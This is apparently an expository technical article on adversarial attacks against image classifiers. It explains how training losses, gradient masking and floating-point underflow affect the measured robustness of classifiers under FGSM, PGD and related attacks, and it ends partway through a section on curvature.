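# Training losses for image classifiers and their robustness to single-step and multi-step adversarial attacks

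## Image classifiers, training losses and gradient attacks

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or truck. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which have many adjustable weights. Training adjusts these weights until a chosen measure of error, the training loss, is small on a collection of labelled pictures. Around 2013, researchers began to report that networks with excellent accuracy on ordinary test pictures mislabelled the same pictures after changes too small for a person to notice. A picture altered in this way is called an adversarial example, and a procedure for computing one is called an attack.

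Many proposed defenses leave the network unchanged and replace the usual training loss, cross-entropy, with another. These losses are often reported to improve accuracy under attack, but such results are hard to interpret. Most attacks follow the gradient of a loss with respect to the pixels, so a classifier trained with a new loss may be harder to fool, or it may be just as easy to fool but have gradients that are less useful for finding adversarial images.

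### Logits, cross-entropy and margin

For a picture x the network computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits; write z(i) for the logit of class i. The class with the largest logit is the prediction. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p(i) = exp z(i) / Σⱼ exp z(j)

If y is the true class, the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on that class:

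CE(x, y) = −log p(y)

The margin is z(y) minus the largest other logit. A positive margin means a correct prediction.

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, the picture shows a cat, and the logits are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The cross-entropy is 0.41 and the margin is 1. If an attacker alters the picture slightly and the logits become 1.2, 1.5 and 0.3, the probability of cat falls to 0.363, the cross-entropy rises to 1.01, the margin drops to −0.3, and the prediction changes to dog.

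Cross-entropy and margin moved together here, as they usually do, but a lower cross-entropy does not always mean a better margin. If the first class is the true one, logits of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9 give a correct prediction with a cross-entropy of 1.03, while logits of 1.0, 1.1 and −3.0 give a wrong prediction with a cross-entropy of 0.75. With three classes, a loss below log 2 (0.69) guarantees a correct prediction and a loss above log 3 (1.10) guarantees a wrong one, but a loss between those values can accompany either. An attacker who increases cross-entropy is therefore using a proxy for the actual goal of a negative margin.

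### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what the classifier is robust against. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

An attacker's capability usually means a perturbation budget, ε. Most of the work on training losses measures it in the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, so an attacker can move every pixel value up or down by at most ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used ε = 8 on the scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. That lets an attacker shift each of 3,072 numbers by about three percent of its range. Other papers, such as *Obfuscated Gradients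 Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), put pixel values between 0 and 1 and report the same budget as 0.031. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues chose 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. Budgets above 0.5 on that scale don't make sense because, as they point out, an attacker could then turn any picture into uniform grey.

Real attackers are not confined to this cube. Carlini and colleagues call the threat model highly limited, but argue that it is still useful because a classifier that fails inside the cube will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

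Attackers differ in how much they know about the classifier. A white-box attacker has the architecture and the weights and can compute any gradient. A black-box attacker has less, perhaps only the probabilities or labels the classifier returns for submitted pictures, or a similar network on which to prepare adversarial examples in the hope that they also fool the target. Claims about how training losses affect robustness nearly always concern white-box attacks. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a defense should hold up even when the opponent knows how it works.

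An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it returns one particular wrong label. The distinction matters most when classes are similar. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) note in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that an untargeted attack on ImageNet, which has many fine-grained categories, may only swap one breed of sled dog for another. Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one. This is why, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) observe in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, papers proposing attacks tend to report targeted results, which are harder to achieve, while papers proposing defenses tend to report results against untargeted attacks, which are harder to defend against.

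### Robust accuracy and why attacks overstate it

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under every perturbation within the attacker's budget. An attack tries only some of these perturbations, so it can miss an adversarial example. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) therefore describes its attack results as upper bounds on robust accuracy.

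Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true figure, because the attack may miss some adversarial examples. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test pictures correctly and an attack fools it on 350 of those, so the paper reports a robust accuracy of 55%. If 100 of the remaining 550 pictures have adversarial versions within the budget that the attack missed, the true figure is 45%, but the measurement doesn't show the gap. A second attack that succeeds on 60 of those 100 lowers the bound to 49%. Adding attacks can never raise the bound, provided a picture counts as a failure when any attack succeeds. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses this reasoning to propose AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, as a minimum test.

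An exhaustive search of the cube would determine a network's true robustness, but it is infeasible for networks of useful size. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) notes that the exact problem is NP-complete for networks built from piecewise-linear parts, so in practice the computation required can grow extremely fast with network size. Formal verification proves lower bounds on robustness, though usually for networks trained with verification in mind. The gap between a proven lower bound and the result of the best attack so far is often wide, and almost every figure in the literature on training losses comes from attacks.

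### FGSM, BIM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They replaced the loss L near the picture by its straight-line approximation, L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇ₓL, where ∇ₓL is the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each pixel value. If no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, the approximation is largest when every entry takes the full ε in the direction of its own gradient's sign. Hence:

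x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

If three pixels have values of 100, 150 and 30, with loss gradients of 0.02, −0.5 and 0.0001, and the budget is 8, FGSM moves them to 108, 142 and 38, because it uses only the sign of each gradient. The third pixel moves by the full 8 even though it barely affects the loss. For a linear two-class model (logistic regression), this produces the highest loss possible within the budget, but for a deep network it is only a guess, because it relies on the gradient at the original image. The linear model also explains how such small changes can do harm. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, changing each input by ε shifts the score by εmn, so the harm grows with the number of pixels.

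The basic iterative method, BIM, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced, breaks the move into short steps of size α and computes a fresh gradient after each:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)))

Clip moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the boundary, and keeps all values between 0 and 255. With α = 1, the first update changes the three pixels to 101, 149 and 31. The attack then recomputes the gradient at the new picture. If the sign for the last pixel has flipped, the next update gives 102, 148 and 30. FGSM cannot make this correction because it takes a single step. Kurakin and colleagues set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is ten for a budget of 8. They chose this number to let the attack reach the edge of the cube with a moderate amount of computation.

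Projected gradient descent, PGD, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, uses the same update from a random starting point:

x₀ = x + u, with each entry of u drawn evenly from [−ε, ε]

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)))

Π is projection, which moves a point to the nearest allowed one. For the ℓ∞ cube, this is clipping. Suppose the random start is 107, 145 and 33, the step size is 2, and the signs are plus, minus, plus. The step gives 109, 143 and 35. The first pixel is now 9 away from its original 100, so projection sets it to 108. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took 7 such steps during training and 20 in their hardest test. Because the start is random, an attacker can run PGD several times on one picture and keep the result that is worst for the classifier. Carlini and colleagues regard BIM and PGD as nearly identical apart from the random start, and advise against presenting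 them as two independent tests.

All three attacks have targeted versions, in which the attacker picks a wrong class t and steps against the gradient of L(x, t) to lower the loss for that class.

### Three meanings of attack strength

When a paper claims resistance to a "strong attack", "strong" may refer to any of three quantities. One is the budget ε, which determines which images the attacker may use. Raising ε makes the classifier's task harder, whatever the attack algorithm.

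Another is search effort, meaning the number of steps, their size and the number of restarts. FGSM and ten-step BIM, both at ε = 8, search the same cube, but BIM searches it more thoroughly. However, Croce and Hein argue that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength, because with a fixed step size the loss tends to level off after a few iterations and the remaining ones do little.

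Then there is the attack loss, the function L that the attacker climbs. Nothing obliges the attacker to use the loss the defender trained with. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner compared seven objectives in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), and the one that now bears their initials, the CW loss, is just the margin with its sign reversed:

CW(x, y) = −z(y) + max over i ≠ y of z(i)

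It is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong. Tramèr and colleagues call an attack loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack, and warn that even a perfect optimiser can fail with an inconsistent loss. Cross-entropy falls slightly short of this standard. In the pair of logit examples above, an optimiser that kept the point with the higher cross-entropy would keep the correctly classified one. The more common complaint about cross-entropy is that its gradient can vanish when the classifier is very confident. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists several replacements, some of which rescale the logits before taking a gradient.

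Much confusion comes from changing one of these quantities and attributing the effect to another. Comparing FGSM with PGD, for example, changes the number of steps, the step size and the starting point at once. Tables can also use the same name for different attacks. The original Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake, with no fixed budget. Mądry and colleagues use "CW" to mean PGD within a fixed budget, with the CW loss in place of cross-entropy.

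### Adversarial training, gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Adversarial training fits the classifier on attacked pictures. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem over the weights θ:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. PGD alters each batch of pictures against the current weights, then the training algorithm takes one step on the weights using the altered batch. By Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, the gradient at the exact inner maximum gives a valid direction for the outer problem. The theorem's assumptions do not strictly hold here, because the networks have kinks and the attack finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues base their case on the steady fall in loss they see in experiments. An earlier version from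 Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM for the inner problem and gave clean and attacked pictures equal weight in the loss.

The loss L appears both inside and outside the maximum. Researchers who change the loss in adversarial training must therefore choose whether to change it for the attack, the weight update or both, which are three different experiments.

De Palma and colleagues state formally that an attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so adversarial training reduces a lower bound. Training can do this by making the network more resistant to perturbations or by making the attack worse at finding harmful ones. Training with single-step attacks is especially prone to the second outcome, which is called catastrophic overfitting when it happens suddenly.

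Gradient masking occurs when adversarial inputs exist within the budget but the gradients do not lead an attack to them. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" only for defenses whose design makes masking unavoidable, not for those in which it arises during training.

An adaptive attack is designed for the specific defense under test, with full knowledge of how that defense works. It may need a new attack loss, a different way of obtaining gradients, or a method that uses no gradients at all. Running a standard attack with its default settings does not count as an adaptive attack.

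### Four families of alternative losses

The alternatives to cross-entropy are easiest to sort by the part of the training problem they alter.

Some losses change the target. Ordinary cross-entropy compares the probabilities with a target of 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Label smoothing softens the target, for instance to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 in the cat example. The loss is then smallest when the probabilities equal those values, which happens when the cat logit is 2.89 above the other two, and it rises if the margin grows further. Other losses give each class a codeword, a target vector that often has more entries than there are classes, and the prediction is the class whose codeword is nearest to the output. Attacks that assume one logit per class don't work on these models. *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial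 Robustness* (2018) therefore uses a version of the Carlini–Wagner objective that compares distances between outputs and target vectors instead of logits.

Other losses keep the target and change the penalty for missing it. Squared error adds up the squared differences between output and target. For the original cat picture, with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, it is 0.18. Researchers developed noise-robust losses for training sets with wrong labels. Cross-entropy grows without limit as the probability of the labelled class approaches zero, so a few mislabelled pictures can dominate training. Noise-robust losses cap or flatten the penalty to prevent this. They were later also used against adversarial examples.

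A third family works on the geometry of the features, the numbers in the last hidden layer from which the network computes the logits. Centre-based losses pull the features of each picture towards a central point for its class, and may push the centres apart. Prototype methods drop the usual logits and classify a picture by its distance to one or more representative points per class. Both aim for compact, well-separated clusters, in the hope that a small perturbation cannot move a picture's features from one class's cluster to another's.

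The remaining family adds terms for attacked inputs. Its best-known member is TRADES, from Hongyang Zhang and colleagues in 2019:

CE(x, y) + β · max over x′ of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

The first term rewards accuracy on the clean picture. The second penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs for the clean picture and for an attacked version x′ within the budget. It measures this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution lies from another, and does not use the true label. β sets the balance between the two terms. Successors to TRADES change the divergence or give more weight to pictures that the classifier gets wrong or nearly gets wrong. Losses of this kind need an attack at every training step, and a fair baseline for them is adversarial training with plain cross-entropy. A loss from the other families can be used on clean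 pictures alone, with the ordinary amount of computation, or can replace L in the min-max problem.

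## How the training loss changes the gradient an attack follows

A gradient attack calculates each pixel's influence on the loss by combining how the loss responds to each logit with how each logit responds to the pixel. The logits' response to the pixel depends on the network's weights, and therefore on everything that went into training. A short formula gives the loss's response to the logits, and it explains the best-understood way a training loss can make attacks fail without making the classifier harder to fool.

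### The gradient of cross-entropy

In terms of logits, cross-entropy is −z(y) + log Σⱼ exp z(j). Its gradient with respect to the picture is

∇ₓCE = −(1 − p(y)) ∇ₓz(y) + Σ over i ≠ y of p(i) ∇ₓz(i)

The probabilities sum to one, so 1 − p(y) is the combined probability of the wrong classes, or rivals. The sum can therefore run over rivals alone:

∇ₓCE = Σ over i ≠ y of p(i) g(i),  where g(i) = ∇ₓ[z(i) − z(y)]

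The vector g(i) lists how fast rival i's logit rises relative to the true class's logit as each pixel value increases. The gradient of cross-entropy is the sum of these vectors, each weighted by the rival's probability. In the earlier cat example, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, dog has weight 0.245 and truck 0.090.

As p(y) approaches 1, all the weights approach zero and the gradient vanishes. At p(y) = 0.9999, the weights on the other classes sum to 0.0001.

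### The gradient of squared error

With two classes and a true-class probability of p, both softmax outputs differ from their targets by 1 − p, so the squared error is 2(1 − p)². The derivative of p with respect to the true logit is p(1 − p). By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to the true logit has size 4p(1 − p)², or 2p(1 − p)² if the program averages over the two outputs instead of summing them. For cross-entropy, the size is 1 − p.

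The extra factor of 1 − p makes the squared-error gradient shrink sooner as p approaches 1. At p = 0.99, the cross-entropy factor is 0.01 and the averaged squared-error factor is 0.0002. The squared-error gradient also shrinks when the classifier is confidently wrong. At p = 0.01, the cross-entropy factor is 0.99 and the averaged squared-error factor is 0.02.

The same factors multiply the weight updates during training, so they affect how large the logits become. If training acted directly on the gap between the true logit and a single rival, the gap would grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps under cross-entropy, and half as fast under squared error. Real networks are more complicated, but this suggests that neither loss should push gaps into the hundreds in any feasible training run with an ordinary output layer. Gaps that large are usually a sign that the network computes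 its logits in an unusual way.

With more than two classes, squared error gives rival i the weight

2p(i) [p(i) + p(y) − Σⱼ p(j)²]

For the cat picture this is 0.196 for dog and 0.044 for truck. Dog now counts 4.4 times as much as truck, compared with 2.7 times under cross-entropy, so squared error gives more weight to the strongest rival. This can reverse the direction in which FGSM changes a pixel. For example, suppose increasing a pixel by one unit raises dog's score relative to cat's by 1 and lowers truck's by 3.5. The cross-entropy gradient is 0.245 − 3.5 × 0.090 = −0.07, so FGSM darkens the pixel, while the squared-error gradient is 0.196 − 3.5 × 0.044 = +0.04, so FGSM brightens it.

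### Why small gradients are harmless until they reach zero

Because FGSM and ℓ∞ PGD use only the gradient's sign, a vanishing gradient would cost them nothing in exact arithmetic.

With two classes there is only one rival, and cross-entropy and squared error both give a positive multiple of the same vector g. They produce the same FGSM picture and, from the same starting point, the same PGD path. Any difference in measured robustness between two such attacks on one network must then come from the arithmetic. (Two networks trained with the two losses are another matter, because their weights differ and so does g.)

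Limited numerical precision can make the gradient exactly zero. Suppose the true class's logit is 0 and the only other logit is −200, roughly the situation in a centre-loss defense published in 2020. The other class's probability is about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero, which is called underflow. The true class's probability is then exactly 1, both terms of the gradient are zero, and the sign of zero is zero. FGSM adds 8 × 0 to every pixel and returns the original picture. BIM recomputes the gradient at that same picture and gets zero at every step, and PGD stays at its random starting point.

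*Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) shows that this happens once the gap between the top two logits reaches about 16.6 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103 in 32-bit and 744 in 64-bit.

Rounding can distort the gradient at smaller gaps than underflow does. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the gap passes about 17, adding the rival's exponential to 1 gives exactly 1. A program that applies the first gradient formula literally then computes 1 − p(y) as zero and loses the term for the true logit. The rival's probability is stored separately and stays nonzero, so the attack still has a gradient to follow, but that gradient accounts only for raising the rival's logit, not for lowering the true one.

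### Dividing the logits by a constant

If this account is right, dividing every logit by the same number should make a masked classifier easier to attack. The division changes the gradient the attack follows but does not change the classifier's prediction for any image, so its true robustness stays the same.

Croce and Hein took a CIFAR-10 network that Matan Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019 and divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. They then attacked it on 1,000 test images, using 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy with a perturbation budget of 0.031. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling alone made the robustness estimate much more accurate.

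The gap between the network's top two logits explains why. Yu and Xu plotted this gap and found values up to about 25,000. Dividing a gap of 20,000 by 100 leaves 200, which still causes underflow in 32-bit arithmetic, but dividing it by 1,000 leaves 20, which is small enough to avoid it.

The network classifies 81.30% of clean images correctly. Croce and Hein's improved version of PGD, with cross-entropy as the attack loss, left accuracy at 79.67%, while their full set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%. The cross-entropy attack alone therefore overstated the network's robustness by more than 39 percentage points. Atzmon and colleagues had avoided this error in their own evaluation, which reported 43.17%.

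Adding steps did not reveal that attacks on cross-entropy overestimated the network's robustness. Yu and Xu report that, with cross-entropy as the attack loss, FGSM left 79.83% accuracy and 100-step PGD left 79.79%. The table's caption names a TRADES network, but the figures match the Atzmon network. With a rescaled attack loss, the same two attacks left 49.76% and 40.06%. Someone who saw only the cross-entropy results might conclude that the network resists single-step and multi-step attacks equally well.

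### The margin loss and the logit ratio

The Carlini–Wagner loss is the margin with its sign reversed. It does not use probabilities, so underflow in the softmax cannot affect it. Its gradient is g for the strongest rival class, with a weight of 1 however confident the classifier is.

The value of the Carlini–Wagner loss still depends on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that a sufficiently extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Their alternative is the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, DLR. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the largest, second-largest and third-largest logits,

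DLR(x, y) = −[z(y) − max over i ≠ y of z(i)] / (z₁ − z₃)

Adding a constant to every logit leaves the numerator and denominator unchanged, and multiplying every logit by a positive constant scales both by the same factor, which cancels. DLR therefore changes only when the logits change in a way that could affect the decision. For the cat picture it is −1/2, and it would still be −1/2 if the logits were 2,000, 1,000 and 0. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the prediction is correct and is positive only when the prediction is wrong.

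The denominator also changes the direction of the attack. For a correctly classified image, the quotient rule gives a gradient proportional to g for the second-placed class minus a fraction of g for the third-placed class, where the fraction is the absolute value of the DLR loss. DLR thus pushes the image toward the second-placed class and away from the third, and the push away from the third weakens as the second-placed class's logit approaches the true class's.

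The table compares the weights that five attack losses put on the two rivals of the cat picture, with the original logits and with logits 1,000 times larger, in 32-bit arithmetic. The last row is MIFPE, a rescaled form of cross-entropy that the next subsection explains.

| Attack loss | Dog (2, 1, 0) | Truck (2, 1, 0) | Dog (2000, 1000, 0) | Truck (2000, 1000, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0 | 0 |
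| Squared error | 0.196 | 0.044 | 0 | 0 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DLR | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.0005 | −0.00025 |
| MIFPE | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.000245 | 0.000090 |

Multiplying the logits by 1,000 also multiplies each g by 1,000, so DLR and MIFPE end up with the same gradient as before.

Croce and Hein compared cross-entropy, Carlini–Wagner and DLR as attack losses on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. They used Auto-PGD (APGD), their version of PGD, which starts with large steps and halves the step size when progress stalls. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with Carlini–Wagner and 48.53% with DLR. On individual networks, Carlini–Wagner was up to 21 points weaker than DLR and never more than 5 points stronger.

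These averages combine very different results. In Yu and Xu's tests of 19 CIFAR-10 networks, switching from cross-entropy to Carlini–Wagner lowered measured accuracy by 39 points on the Atzmon network and by at most about 6 points on any other. On three networks, the switch made the attack slightly weaker. Cross-entropy is also still useful against classifiers with random components. A picture that is only just misclassified may be classified correctly on the next run, so it helps that raising cross-entropy keeps lowering confidence in the true class after the first mistake.

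### Rescaling inside the attack

Yu and Xu kept cross-entropy and built the rescaling into it. Their loss, MIFPE (short for "minimizing the impact of floating-point errors"), divides the logits by the current gap Δ between the largest two before applying the softmax:

MIFPE(z, y) = CE(T · z / Δ, y),  with T around 1

MIFPE recalculates Δ at every step but treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. The top two logits always enter the softmax about one unit apart, so underflow cannot remove the runner-up's contribution. Unlike the Carlini–Wagner loss and DLR, MIFPE can still use the logits of all classes.

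With 100 steps per attack, MIFPE beat cross-entropy on all 19 CIFAR-10 networks, by 39.06 points on the Atzmon network and by 0.86 to 7.58 points on the rest. It beat the Carlini–Wagner margin loss by 0.01 to 2.24 points. The smallest of those gains came on the Atzmon network, where underflow is the main problem and the margin loss had already solved it. MIFPE's advantage over the margin loss must therefore come from something other than fixing underflow.

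In 2025, Yu and colleagues tried to justify the choice of T theoretically. They bound the relative error of the gradient by a fixed maximum error divided by the size of the gradient's main term, then choose the scale that makes this term largest. With two classes, the term is proportional to t / (1 + eᵗ), which peaks at t = 1.28, close to the value of 1 that worked in practice. Their loss, T-MIFPE, recomputes the best t at each step.

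The bound treats rounding error as a fixed amount, which is reasonable for the subtraction 1 − p(y), where two nearly equal numbers cancel. But floating-point errors are generally proportional to the size of the number, so a gradient that is small only because the scale is small does not lose relative accuracy in this way. T-MIFPE's measured gains over MIFPE are below 0.2 points on every network, and it was slightly weaker on both ImageNet networks. GAMA-PGD, an attack that starts with an extra term for the squared distance between clean and attacked outputs, is ahead of T-MIFPE on two of three CIFAR-100 networks and on both ImageNet networks in the paper's own table, although the paper claims consistent improvement over it.

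### What floating-point error leaves unexplained

Most of the networks on which MIFPE helps have logits far too small to cause underflow. Yu and Xu found logit gaps below 10 on a TRADES network, where MIFPE improved on cross-entropy by 2 points. The gaps were below 1 on a network trained with hypersphere embedding, a method that normalises features and weights, and there the improvement was 7.6 points. Yu and Xu attribute such cases to rounding. To support this, they held T fixed throughout the attack and found that attack success varied with T in much the same way as the gradient's relative error, with success highest and error lowest near T = 1.

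The same paper contains evidence against this explanation. Yu and Xu repeated the test on the TRADES network in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, and ordinary PGD gave almost the same robust accuracy each time. The rescaled attack also followed a similar curve at all three precisions, though underflow set in at different points. They conclude that higher precision is not a practical solution. But rounding errors are billions of times smaller in 64-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit, so if rounding weakened the attack, most of the weakness should have disappeared.

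Another possible explanation, based on the gradient formula, is that rescaling the logits changes the rival classes' relative probabilities, and hence the direction of the gradient, even without rounding error. With logits of 0.9 for the true class and 0.8 and 0.4 for two rivals, cross-entropy weights the rivals 1.5 to 1. MIFPE first multiplies the logits by 10, which changes the ratio to 55 to 1. With logits of 20, 10 and 8, cross-entropy weights the rivals 7.4 to 1, and MIFPE weights them 1.2 to 1. So MIFPE weights the rivals more evenly than cross-entropy when the true class leads by a wide margin, and concentrates more on the strongest rival when the margin is small. Yu and Xu's experiment changed these weights along with the rounding error, so it can't separate the two effects.

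In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) found that unusually small logits made an attack less effective on one of 19 CIFAR-10 networks. The network, by Jin and Rinard, has logits close to zero and a top probability that never reaches 0.51. APGD on cross-entropy left it at 52.34% accuracy, and rescaling the logits lowered this to 18.29%. Replacing cross-entropy with the Euclidean distance between the probabilities and their target, which has the same gradient direction as squared error, made little further difference (18.13%). Adding random noise to the outputs at each step reduced accuracy to 7.54%.

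Underflow cannot explain why cross-entropy fails on this network, and the mixture of rivals explains only part of it. The runner-up is the only rival in the Carlini–Wagner loss, yet that loss left the network at 47.78%, while DLR left it at 21.33%. Multiplying the Carlini–Wagner loss by a constant would not change the sign of its gradient, so DLR's advantage probably comes more from its changing denominator than from its overall scale. Adding noise also helped, which suggests that the attack was getting stuck at poor points. Schwinn and colleagues combined the rescaling, the distance and the noise in a loss named Jitter, which beat the other three losses on all 19 networks, though on most of them it led the next best by less than one point.

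### Using two losses in one attack

Concentrating on the runner-up can also make an attack fail. Suppose the pixel that raises dog's relative score by 1 per unit and lowers truck's by 3.5 can move by at most 0.8, and that dog starts 1 behind cat and truck starts 2 behind. The Carlini–Wagner attack brightens the pixel because dog is the runner-up, but at the limit dog is still 0.2 behind. The attack is stuck there, because dog remains the runner-up and the gradient keeps pointing the same way. Cross-entropy darkens the pixel instead, and truck finishes 0.8 ahead of cat. The margin loss fails here even though everything is linear and no number is close to underflow. One can just as easily construct a case in which truck's contribution to the gradient makes cross-entropy fail and the margin loss succeeds.

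Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, use a similar linear example to argue for switching losses during a single run. They divided 100 steps of PGD into equal stages, each with its own loss, and tested the result on 25 robust networks. They started every attack at the clean image to remove chance from the comparison. Cross-entropy followed by either Carlini–Wagner or DLR beat both of its component losses on every network. Average robust accuracy under cross-entropy followed by Carlini–Wagner was 1.05 points lower on CIFAR-10, and 2.08 points lower on ImageNet, than under the better of the two losses used alone.

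Switching from the Carlini–Wagner loss to DLR gained at most 0.06 points. Both losses focus on the runner-up class, so this result is consistent with the idea that cross-entropy helps by broadening the search among rival classes. Using all three losses was best on average for CIFAR-10, but only barely better than using two. Antoniou and colleagues suggest that a third stage leaves too few steps for each loss.

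In April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity reported in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* that the order of the losses matters too. They changed only which loss APGD uses in its initialisation phase and which in its main loop. Using cross-entropy first and DLR second beat plain DLR on all 12 networks they tested, by 0.18 to 1.10 points. They tried the reverse order on eight of these networks, and it was weaker than plain DLR on every one.

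Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured the benefit of the better order by comparing their attacks with targeted APGD. The targeted attack runs separately against several wrong classes, so it doesn't have to guess which one it can reach, but it takes longer. On one CIFAR-10 network it took 1,938 seconds and reduced accuracy to 67.29%. Plain DLR took 276 seconds and reduced it to 68.23%, while the hybrid reduced it to 67.67% in the same time. A variant that spends its first few steps moving away from the tenth-ranked class reduced it to 67.44%. This variant came within 0.2 points of the targeted attack on 11 of the 12 networks and was 0.7 points behind on the other. Al-Najjar and Jelasity contrast their simple sequence with MOS-Attack, a 2025 method that optimises several losses at once.

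Better attack losses leave a larger gap on MNIST. In Yu and Xu's tests, MIFPE reduced the accuracy of the MNIST version of the Atzmon network to 94.67%, almost the same as Carlini–Wagner had. Croce and Hein reduced it to 90.86% with Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses only the classifier's output scores. Following the gradient of a better-scaled loss did not lead to these extra adversarial pictures, even though they were within the same budget. For such pictures, the obstacle is more likely to be g, the way the logits respond to the pixels.

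## Why one gradient step and many steps can disagree

FGSM uses g at the original image, while BIM and PGD recompute it as they move. The two kinds of attack end at the same point if g stays nearly constant throughout the allowed cube, but they can end at very different points if g changes along the way. Curvature is the rate at which a gradient changes from point to point.

### When one step is enough

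With two classes and a margin that is linear in the pixels, g is the same everywhere, and FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the budget ε. It lowers the margin by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model, logistic regression, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It mislabelled 1.6% of the clean digits and 99% of the digits that FGSM had altered with a budget of 0.25. Because the model is linear, the remaining 1% is its true robust accuracy on those digits, and twenty steps of PGD could not reduce it.

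The sign of the gradient is the best move only for an ℓ∞ budget. The general formula in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) gives the direction of the gradient itself as the best move for an ℓ2 budget, which limits the straight-line distance between the two pictures. Pixels with little influence therefore hardly change under an ℓ2 budget.

### How much FGSM can miss

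For a network that is only roughly linear, write m(δ) for the margin after a perturbation δ and take g for the strongest rival:

m(δ) = m(0) − δ · g + r(δ)

The remainder r(δ) is whatever the straight-line approximation leaves out. Suppose curvature contributes at most βε²/2, in either direction, anywhere in the cube. FGSM (here applied to the margin) makes the linear part as small as possible, so

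margin after FGSM ≤ m(0) − ε‖g‖₁ + βε²/2

true worst margin ≥ m(0) − ε‖g‖₁ − βε²/2

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that FGSM misses the true worst case by at most βε². If FGSM leaves a picture with a margin above βε², no attack within the budget can change its label.

The possible miss, βε², grows with the square of the budget. If it is 0.2 at a budget of 8, a picture that keeps a margin of 0.3 after FGSM is safe. At a budget of 16, with the same β, the possible miss is 0.8, so a margin of 0.3 no longer guarantees that the picture is safe. Single-step accuracy is therefore a reliable guide to multi-step accuracy only when the curvature or the budget is small.

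β is larger than one might expect because images have many dimensions. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) derives a similar bound for ℓ2 perturbations. Its curvature term is λ/2 times the squared length of the perturbation, where λ is the largest curvature in any direction. With n pixel values, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can have a squared length of nε², so converting the bound gives β = nλ, or 3,072λ for CIFAR-10.

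Second derivatives are also an awkward way to describe many networks. Those built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, have logits made of flat pieces joined at kinks. The second derivative is zero on every piece, and yet the gradient can change a great deal across the cube. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, avoid this difficulty by measuring the error of the linear approximation directly:

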